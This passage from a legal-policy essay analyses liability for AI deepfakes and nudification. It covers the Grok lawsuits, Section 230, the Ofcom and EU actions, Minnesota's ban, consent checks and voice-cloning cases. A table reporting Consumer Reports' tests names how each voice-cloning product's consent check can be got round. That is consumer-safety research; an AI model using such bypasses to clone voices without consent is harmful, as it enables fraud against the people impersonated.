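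Other parts of the law already treat the misuse of someone's likeness as an injury in itself. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, argues that losing control of one's face and voice damages a person's autonomy, and notes that California lets people sue over realistic intimate fakes even if no viewer believes they are genuine. A court could apply that idea of injury to a product claim. Juries may also be willing to compensate psychological harm from software. A jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health, and Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

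In most states, tort law doesn't let fraud victims use product liability to recover purely financial losses. A firm that wired $243,000 to a thief because of a cloned voice would probably lose its product claim even if it could prove a defect. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say that car makers are liable for defects even when the harm is purely economic, but that can be true under a warranty and generally isn't in tort.

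A victim could avoid the difficulty of putting a dollar value on humiliation by asking for the developer's profits instead. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest measuring those profits either narrowly, as only the money the company saved by leaving out safeguards, or broadly, as everything it earned from the unsafe product.

The choice between the narrow and broad measures strongly affects deterrence. Suppose a feature earns $12 million a year and a filter would cost $5 million a year (both figures are invented). If victims successfully sue in half of the years, the narrow measure, which takes only the $5 million saved by not filtering, costs the company an average of $2.5 million a year, so going without the filter is cheaper. The broad measure, which takes the full $12 million, costs an average of $6 million a year, which makes the filter worth buying.

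There is little precedent for making a company surrender profits to a bystander. One case that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite, a 2005 ruling against Lane Labs, concerned refunds to customers who had bought unapproved health products. In *Garcia*, the claim for unjust enrichment survived because Sewell had allegedly given the company subscription fees and personal data. Conway explained that Florida law requires the plaintiff to have directly given the defendant a benefit. A woman whose photograph a stranger uploads has given the developer nothing. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that a breach of duty towards her should be enough, but they don't explain how thousands of victims would divide one company's profits.

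### Section 230 and a generator's own output

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A social network that carries a fake posted by a user is repeating someone else's content. But the operator of a generator appears to be at least partly responsible for creating the content, because the generator produces a new picture.

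An operator can argue that it merely provided a neutral tool, like a photo editor, but this is much less convincing when the model creates the harmful part of the image. If a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and types "remove her clothes", the model adds the naked body. The argument might work if the generator only brightened the picture, since the user supplied both the photograph and the instruction.

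In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. Section 230 didn't apply because their claim concerned Snap's own design. But in *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York rejected design claims by a man whose former boyfriend had impersonated him on the dating app and sent hundreds of men to find him. The court reasoned that the harm came from profiles the former boyfriend had written.

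Judge John Mendez relied on the same distinction in August 2025 when he ruled against a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes. He said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos" (Washington Examiner, *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*), which is not true of an operator whose model made the video.

Judges have said much less about generators themselves. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested Section 230 would not protect text composed by AI, but his remark was not a ruling. Even Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, who say the statute doesn't protect developers, list it in a footnote as a likely obstacle when a company releases its code.

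In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection, according to Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Cope, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can appeal. Developers sued in California face the same prospect, which gives them a reason to settle before a court decides whether Section 230 covers their models' output.

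### The lawsuits so far

The first class action against xAI over Grok's sexual images was filed in California on 23 January 2026. It alleges that the company failed to add safeguards and chose to profit from humiliating images (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes four plaintiffs. One woman posted a fully clothed photograph on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a sexualised version. Another says Grok made at least six altered images of her in two days. A man found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph.

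The fourth plaintiff isn't alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to turn childhood photos of her into images implying sexual contact between them. She learned of it after police arrested him, and nobody had shared the images on X. Her claim is the clearest test of a generator's liability because no posting platform helped spread the images.

By the end of September, the judge, Casey Pitts, had ruled on procedure:

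| Date | What xAI wanted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | The plaintiffs' real names | Refused, because they reasonably feared harm and retaliation |
| September 2026 | A pause in the case, or its transfer to Texas | Refused |

Kim (2026) reports the July ruling in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports the later one. Neither ruling decided whether Grok is a product or has a defective design. The dispute over transferring the case to Texas shows another difference between bystanders and users. xAI said that the three plaintiffs who used X had agreed to sue there by clicking "Got it" on a notice about new terms. A person who never opened an account has not agreed to any such terms.

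xAI has made a similar argument against Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, who sued it in New York. It sued her in Texas for allegedly breaking its terms of service by bringing her case elsewhere, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

More class actions followed in California. Three plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in March. A later suit alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images the model produces, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If true, this would strengthen a design claim, since xAI would be making its own product more dangerous.

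A British case against the company relies on different laws. Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law after users made sexualised images of her, including a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform. She says the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controls. The company, now called SpaceXSI, replied in a defence dated 29 October 2026 that it "did not determine the content" of users' prompts, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

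SpaceXSI also argues that obviously fictitious images can't invade anyone's privacy. If the court agrees, a victim could lose her claim because viewers know the image is fake, although that knowledge does little to reduce her humiliation. The allegation about rewritten requests could also matter in America, because a company that adds its own details can less easily argue that it provides a neutral tool.

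Victims in a Pennsylvania case may not know which AI companies to sue. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school and several AI companies in federal court in 2026. They say male students made hundreds of sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls while the school failed to act. The complaint doesn't name the AI companies, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

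A plaintiff normally has to prove whose product hurt her, but a picture doesn't necessarily show which generator made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, with each paying according to its share of the market. The drug was essentially the same whoever made it, but image generators have very different safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for fakes made with careless developers' products. A reliable mark identifying the generator would help victims here even if it didn't identify the user.

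### Models that anyone can download

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues give three answers to the problem of people removing the safeguards from code that a company has released. A court could hold the person who changed the code liable instead of the company. It could also find that the company met its duty if its licence forbids removing the safeguards. Finally, removable safeguards still make misuse harder, because changing code takes some skill.

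These answers give up much of the original proposal. The person who removes a filter is often as anonymous and short of money as the users already ruled out as defendants. A developer could satisfy its duty of care very cheaply with a licence it cannot enforce. If a hosted service must pay for filters while an open-weight developer needs only a licence, liability will encourage companies to release models in the form that is hardest to control. Making filters difficult to remove also helps less once one skilled person has posted an unfiltered version that anyone can download.

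Existing law supports some protection for developers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a defective design, even though it knew what the factory was doing, because the machine had been safe when sold. An open-weight developer could rely on this case if its model had durable safeguards on release. Relying on it would be harder if the model readily made sexual fakes from the start, or if users could switch off its only filter in seconds.

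### New laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product, a point that is disputed in the United States. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

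The directive's list of harms is much less helpful to people depicted in fakes. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. A woman who developed depression after classmates shared a fake might qualify, but not one who was humiliated and had no diagnosis. According to the preamble, an invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself, which also excludes most voice fraud. Victims can still use other national laws.

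Deliberate misuse is also a problem for claimants. A company can't reduce its liability merely because a third party helped cause the damage, but the claimant must first show that the product was defective. Courts judge defectiveness by reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the preamble, includes misuse only if it isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. A 13-year-old's use of a nudification tool might qualify, but an adult's planned abuse is harder to include.

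Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away an image model would normally be exempt, but a company that charges for a model, or takes users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software, would not. Companies that give away a model to attract customers to a paid service may have to argue about whether the exemption applies. A business that builds a free model into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the whole product, including that model.

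In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

California has already passed a narrower law, A.B. 316. According to Rothman, it stops defendants from avoiding liability by claiming that an AI tool acted autonomously. Under this law, a developer could not blame the model for a sexual fake but could still blame the user who asked for it.

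## The Grok scandal and the bans on nudification tools

Regulators found the Grok case slow and awkward, even though it should be the easiest case for making a developer prevent likeness misuse. One business was the developer, host and publisher, so it could check a request, inspect the finished picture or take down the post. While regulators investigated, legislators in Minnesota and the European Union banned nudification tools directly.

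### Eleven days of image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter a photograph of a real person by typing a few words. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures in which Grok undressed children, put them in sexual positions or showed them being physically hurt. A briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, calls the result a "deluge" of non-consensual images on X.

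The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in the 11 days after the editing feature launched, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. RAINN, which runs the US National Sexual Assault Hotline, passed the estimates on to Minnesota's legislature. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes RAINN's submission, which puts the rate at 190 sexualised images a minute, or about 65 per cent of all the pictures.

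These are estimates, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity. Some of the pictures may show people who agreed or who don't exist. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is an estimate of how many pictures appear to show children, not a minimum.

If the 65 per cent figure is roughly right, though, a filter would have stopped far fewer harmless requests for each abusive one than in the earlier Sora 2 example. There, one request in 1,000 was abusive, and the checks stopped about 24 harmless videos for each abusive one. If 650 requests in 1,000 were abusive, checks with the same error rates would stop about 640 of them and eight harmless ones. An operator could hardly argue that a filter would have spoiled the feature for ordinary users if most of what the feature made was sexual.

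*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reports that Grok was still making sexualised images of well-known women and of minors on 7 January 2026. By 15 January, X had announced measures to stop users from editing pictures to make them explicit. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, attributes the announcement to mounting pressure from regulators.

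The speed of the change suggests that the precaution was not technically hard. In a later lawsuit, xAI described the function as an "image-editing feature", and the Minnesota Attorney General understands xAI's evidence to mean that the company can switch it off selectively. Switching off a feature takes little engineering work. The larger loss is the lawful editing that stops with it and the business the feature brought in.

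Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter of that year. Both figures are uncertain, but even a team ten times as large would have been a small expense for a company of that size.

SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has since set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation over Grok's images and other matters. Half a billion dollars is about $170 for each of 3 million images. The company seems to expect to pay for little of the harm, though the figure doesn't measure that harm, since it includes unrelated claims and most victims will never sue. One woman who testified in Minnesota about fakes a family friend had made said she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt.

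### Ofcom investigates X but not xAI

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to stop people encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can also order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

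Ofcom had also written to xAI, which replied on 9 January, and was considering whether the developer had broken the law. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside those categories.

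It made surprisingly little difference that the same business built the model and ran the platform. Ofcom could ask whether X had kept illegal pictures away from its users, but not whether xAI should have built a model that made them. A picture that someone generates in a separate app and keeps on his phone may fall outside X's duties. One of the Californian plaintiffs suing xAI is in roughly that position, because nobody had posted her father's images of her on X.

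Even the narrower investigation has been slow. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok over the next two months. In October, it dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from legal pornography. It had found that accounts not verified as adult could sometimes see pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the investigation. By 14 October, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the main question, whether X failed to protect people from illegal images. It promised another update before the end of the year.

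Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that the delay was partly because Ofcom had to establish what Grok had done with nudification. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know," he said, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He also said that X had changed its behaviour, which he counted as an early success. Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, he said, as one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

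That is a fair defence of a regulator with a new law and well-funded opponents. It also describes what Calabresi called tertiary costs, because when a duty depends on whether a company's precautions were proportionate, somebody outside the company has to find out what they were.

### The risk reports that left Grok out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their own services create and to publish a yearly report. X had produced three reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform as low risk.

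X could leave Grok out of its assessment only by treating it as separate from the platform. Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between the two, concludes that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed them all. The European Commission has been investigating X over Grok, and on 3 December 2026 Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome. She wants the Commission to rule that a platform can't choose which of its integrated services to assess.

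She also doubts that Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it hadn't enforced its existing rules. This is persuasive for Grok, because X is a very large platform and the existing rules plainly apply to it, but less so for the rest of the market. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the strongest duties bind only the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often run from outside Europe.

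Britain's data protection regulator and California also opened inquiries soon after Ofcom did, according to CMS. But a state legislature took the quickest official action.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's HF 1606 grew out of a case unrelated to Grok. In February 2026, three women told a state House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made fake sexual pictures of them. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures had gone.

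The bill passed by 197 votes to one, the governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. Reuters called it the first ban of its kind in the country, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The law forbids website operators, software developers and others to let people access, download or use a tool that nudifies. To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the identifiable person, so a cartoon would not count. It is less clear whether the definition covers a nude that a model generates from a singer's name alone, because the model does not start from a photograph.

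Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The state doesn't have to prove that the company knew what its user was doing. There is no safe harbour for companies with good filters, so even if only one request in a hundred gets through, it still counts as a violation. This is strict liability in Calabresi and Hirschoff's sense, and it is much stricter than the design defect claims that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose.

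Unlike the Take It Down Act, the law also covers fakes that nobody shares, though it makes the company behind the tool liable rather than the man who used it. RAINN told the legislature that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

The definition in Minnesota's law doesn't mention consent. A Minnesota service couldn't lawfully turn a woman's holiday photograph into a realistic nude, even at her own request, or add nudity to a studio's film scene, even with the actor's agreement. Few people probably want either, but these cases are the best examples for arguing that the law goes too far.

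### Whether an undressing tool is speech

xAI sued in late July, a few days before the law took effect, calling it "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Both adjectives have technical meanings under the First Amendment. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid. A company can use this argument to defend other people's speech as well as its own, and can ask a court to strike down the whole law before anyone has enforced it. A law is content-based if it singles out speech for what it communicates, and courts uphold such laws only under "strict scrutiny", when the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it.

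xAI conceded that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes made without consent. It also said that it already forbids its users to make them.

The state used that second statement against xAI. Ordinarily, a company that defends its users' rights must have interests in line with theirs, but xAI says it bans users who nudify people, and it has even sued one. The Minnesota Attorney General argued that "X.AI's interests are actually opposed" to those of the users the law affects. This argument is incomplete, because an overbreadth claim is mainly about people whose speech is lawful. The woman who wants a nude of herself has no reason to oppose xAI's lawsuit, even if xAI would also refuse her request under its own rules.

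Next, the state argued that xAI wasn't speaking. The company calls Grok's image generator a tool and a product, and describes its output as images "that users create", so the state said that any speech belongs to the users and that the law regulates what a tool can do. It compared the case with rulings that let governments restrict computer code for printing guns or breaking digital locks. In the digital locks case, the court had likened the software to lock picks, saying that selling them is not a form of expression even if somebody uses them to get at a book.

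xAI is in a difficult position here. It could answer that the pictures are its own expression, but the more credit it takes for them, the weaker its protection under Section 230 becomes in the cases victims have brought against it.

The lock pick comparison isn't quite right, because a lock pick gives someone access to a book that already exists, while a nudification tool's only function is to make a new picture. A law against presses that can print a certain kind of picture would restrict printing, even if the legislature carefully described it as a rule about machinery.

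The state's claim that the law is content-neutral is hard to accept, since nobody can tell whether a tool breaks this law without looking at what its pictures show. As the state pointed out, the Supreme Court does allow some rules that require an official to look at the content, and the state also cited rulings that nudity is not inherently expressive. But in September the Minnesota Attorney General's Office undercut the distinction between tools and pictures in its own publicity by calling HF 1606 a law "banning the publication of AI-nudified images", which describes a restriction on speech.

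The state has a stronger fallback argument, which is that the law isn't overbroad even if it restricts speech. A court can strike it down as overbroad only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. The First Amendment doesn't protect child sexual abuse material or obscenity, and Minnesota's supreme court has upheld the state's law against sharing intimate images without consent. Those categories surely account for far more nudified pictures than consenting adults and film studios do. Nobody seems to have counted, but xAI has the burden of proving that the law is overbroad.

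### Two refusals and a one-sentence order

The district court refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He also held it against xAI that it had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, because he thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have moved faster. Opponents of a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, due to start on the same day, had all sued by 3 June.

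Those reasons concern timing and harm, and they leave the free speech question largely unresolved. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, blocked enforcement while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. The law had been enforceable for about two months.

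Courts normally ask whether the party seeking an injunction will probably win, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota. It is hard to infer more, because the order's one sentence doesn't explain why xAI's case differed from an earlier one the state had relied on. In that case, also about free speech, the same court overturned an injunction earlier in 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't separately shown irreparable harm.

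If Minnesota loses, a legislature could try again with an exception for people who consent, which would remove the most sympathetic examples of overbreadth. The European Union's ban includes such an exception, but the first evidence of how operators treat it is not encouraging.

### The European ban on its first day

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the text. Nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes lifelike nude or sexual pictures, videos or recordings of an identifiable real person, unless that person has given explicit, informed consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

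The Commission reads this narrowly, because a literal reading would forbid almost every capable image generator, since almost all of them occasionally produce such a picture. A system may stay on the market if it has "adequate technical safeguards" against these uses. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples, and other accounts add training the model to refuse and classifying its output. Most large hosted services already do these things. Regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as adequate.

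| | Minnesota's HF 1606 | EU ban | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Anyone who lets people use a nudification tool | Anyone who sells, deploys or uses one | Services on which users share content, and some others |
| Does consent matter? | No | Yes, if explicit and informed | Yes |
| Do good safeguards protect the company? | No | Yes, if adequate | Yes, if proportionate |
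| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per violation | €35m or 7% of turnover | £18m or 10% of revenue |
| What has happened | Blocked on 2 October 2026, pending appeal | Applies from 2 December 2026 | X under investigation since 12 January 2026 |

Researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis checked the ten most popular nudification sites as the ban began. Nine were still accessible from at least two EU countries (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which cites an article in WIRED. The only safeguard was a checkbox for users to confirm that they had the necessary consent.

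The woman in the test picture didn't exist, so undressing her did not itself break a rule about identifiable people. But the sites had no way of knowing that, and a user could tick the same box for a photograph of a real stranger. For a site that sells undressing, an adequate safeguard would have to block most of what it sells. Such a site could argue that its safeguards qualify for the exception, but it could not realistically comply.

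An audit on the first day can show that operators didn't fear the ban enough to leave in advance, but not whether the ban will work. One site, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The leading sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. Even if Europe fully blocked them all, about five-sixths of the visits would be unaffected.

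RAINN gave Minnesota's legislature an older figure of 200 million visits to 16 nudification sites in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. The two counts cover different sites, so they don't show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that the business has shrunk.

National enforcement was also not ready. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a statement from the Austrian Green party, whose members had campaigned for the ban (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI office, which will matter because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there, was five months old. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission's first public step was to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading. Unlike those companies, the operators of nudification sites may not have offices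 in Europe or reply to official letters.

Shultz and colleagues had already identified two gaps, what they call gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and want the ban to cover both. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The headline figure of one in six women members is broader than it sounds, since only eight had manipulated sexual images of themselves on a live page. Another 22 members appeared on gateway sites, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. These sites make no images, so a ban on AI systems may not cover them.

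### Strict liability or reasonable care

Minnesota and the EU disagree about what should happen to a company that takes precautions and fails anyway. The Grok case offers some evidence for Minnesota's answer. Ofcom has to decide whether X's risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient" and its safety measures proportionate, and after nine months of formal information-gathering it hadn't reached a provisional view. Under a strict rule, a regulator would need only the original photograph, the nude, and proof that the company's tool had made the nude from the photograph.

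Shavell's argument about scale also supports strict liability here. xAI chose to offer a "Spicy" mode and to make image editing available to everyone on X, and a court that asks only whether the filter was good enough may never examine those decisions.

The objection is that lawful users may lose out, and how much depends largely on the size of the penalty. Suppose a general-purpose editing service receives 1,000 attempts a year to digitally undress somebody in Minnesota, and its filter stops all but 20 (these figures are invented). A stricter filter would let only ten through, but would also refuse 50,000 more harmless edits.

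If each fake does $50,000 of harm, as in the earlier examples, the stricter filter prevents $500,000 of harm, so it is worth having if the lost edits are worth less than $10 each. A company that is strictly liable for exactly the harm it causes would make the same comparison, and so would a court that judged reasonable care correctly. But if every violation cost the company the maximum of $500,000, the stricter filter would save it $5 million. The company would then refuse the 50,000 edits even if they were worth $90 each.

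A penalty of ten times the harm can still be sensible if the state catches only one violation in ten, because the expected penalty then equals the harm. The actual detection rate may be even lower, since victims rarely report violations. But a company like xAI, whose pictures appeared publicly on its own social network, is much easier to catch than a service that sends them privately. A single high penalty could therefore make companies like xAI too cautious while barely affecting private services.

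The case for strict liability is strong for tools sold for undressing people, because they have few lawful uses to lose. The remaining problem is enforcing it against operators abroad. A general-purpose editor is valuable mainly for its lawful uses, and a duty of reasonable care protects those better than strict liability would, provided that the regulator can find out what the company actually does.

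The law can't sort tools only by how their makers describe them. xAI offered Grok as a general image editor, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about two-thirds of what it made in those 11 days was sexual. A legislature could instead apply the strict rule to any service whose output is largely sexual pictures of real people. An operator that wanted the gentler standard would then have to measure its output and show the regulator the results.

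## Fine-tuning services, voice-cloning services and model-hosting sites

Fine-tuning and voice-cloning services can get the earliest warning of likeness misuse, because a customer has to send them about twenty photographs of one person, or a minute of that person's speech, before any fake exists.

Model-hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face can act slightly later, when somebody uploads a finished adapter. Any of these companies might be the cheapest cost avoider, but only for fakes that pass through them, and only if the people they refuse can't easily find another way.

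### Live consent checks

A fine-tuning service can protect a woman without knowing who she is or keeping a list of faces. It can ask for a short live video of the person in the photographs and check that the faces match. A voice-cloning service can ask the speaker to read out a sentence it has just chosen. Either service can then tell whether the person took part.

Suppose a service trains 100,000 models of individual people a year and each live check costs $2 (these figures are invented). The checks cost $200,000 a year. If an incident does $50,000 of harm, as in the earlier examples, the checks break even if they prevent four incidents a year, or one for every 25,000 models. If they also deter 10,000 lawful customers who would each have gained $20 from the service, the total cost rises to $400,000, and the checks have to prevent eight incidents a year to break even.

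A customer could get past a voice-cloning service's consent check by tricking the speaker into making the required recording, or by faking it with another tool. The recording also doesn't show which uses the speaker agreed to, since an actor might accept a training video but not an advertisement. Some lawful customers would fail the check, such as a patient who has lost her voice and has only old recordings of it, or a satirist who wants to imitate a politician. A company could review these cases individually, but that would cost more.

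Other precautions provide less evidence of consent. Checking a customer's identity documents makes the customer easier to trace, but doesn't show that the person in the photographs agreed. Reviewing the photographs can catch nudity or pictures of children, but a reviewer can't tell from ordinary holiday photographs whether the person in them supplied them.

The larger gap is that someone who wants to misuse a likeness may not need a company. Hawkins and colleagues report that people can train an adapter from as few as 20 images in about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Home computers with that much graphics memory are expensive, but ordinary shops sell them.

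### Six voice-cloning products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). The prices in the table come from NBC News' *AI can steal your voice*.

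| Product | Check before cloning | Way round it | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar statement | Make a false statement | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | Make a false statement | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar statement | Make a false statement | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | Make a false statement | Free |
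| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | Play a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Make the statement with a clone from another service | Free |

Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. A company that asks for nothing else would have trouble helping the police find a fraudster.

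These results cover one person's voice in early 2025, and a company can change its sign-up page in a day. But they show that other companies could have done more at little cost, since Descript already did so without charging for a clone.

Descript's check was also weaker because its competitors didn't have one. A thief could clone someone's voice with a service that only asked him to tick a box, then have the clone read Descript's consent statement. If every service required a recorded statement, he would need a cloning tool from outside the industry, such as an open-weight model. Each company's precautions would then make the others' more effective, which is a good argument for a common rule.

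### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

When Consumer Reports tested Lovo, two professional voice actors were already suing the company. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had accepted recording jobs through the freelancing site Fiverr, believing the recordings were for research. They later discovered their voices in YouTube videos and podcasts, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. They accuse Lovo of using AI to clone their voices and selling the clones.

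On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the actors' trademark claims against Lovo and most of their copyright claims. Copyright can protect a recording, but it doesn't stop someone from imitating the voice on it. According to the law firm Fredrikson, one copyright claim survived because Lovo had allegedly used an original recording in promotional material beyond what the licence allowed. The judge also let the actors redraft a second copyright claim.

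Their claims under state law were more successful. New York's Civil Rights Law forbids the commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice without permission. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover digital replicas of living people because a recent amendment addressed replicas of the dead. The judge disagreed because the law had protected living people before the amendment, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). He also allowed the claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices to proceed.

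Lovo argued that the actors had missed a one-year deadline for suing. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument because the model was arguably replicating the actors' voices again each time it generated a clip. If other courts agree, a company can't escape a claim by keeping a clone on sale until the deadline passes.

The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, not whether the allegations were true. Its reasoning also applies better to voice actors than to most fraud victims. Lovo allegedly made these clones itself and sold them under its own name, which is plainly commercial use. If a stranger uploads a woman's voice, the company can argue that the customer, not the company, used it, even though the company earned a fee from him. She also has no contract with the company to enforce. Newer state laws on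 voice replicas may help her more.

### How many models depict real people

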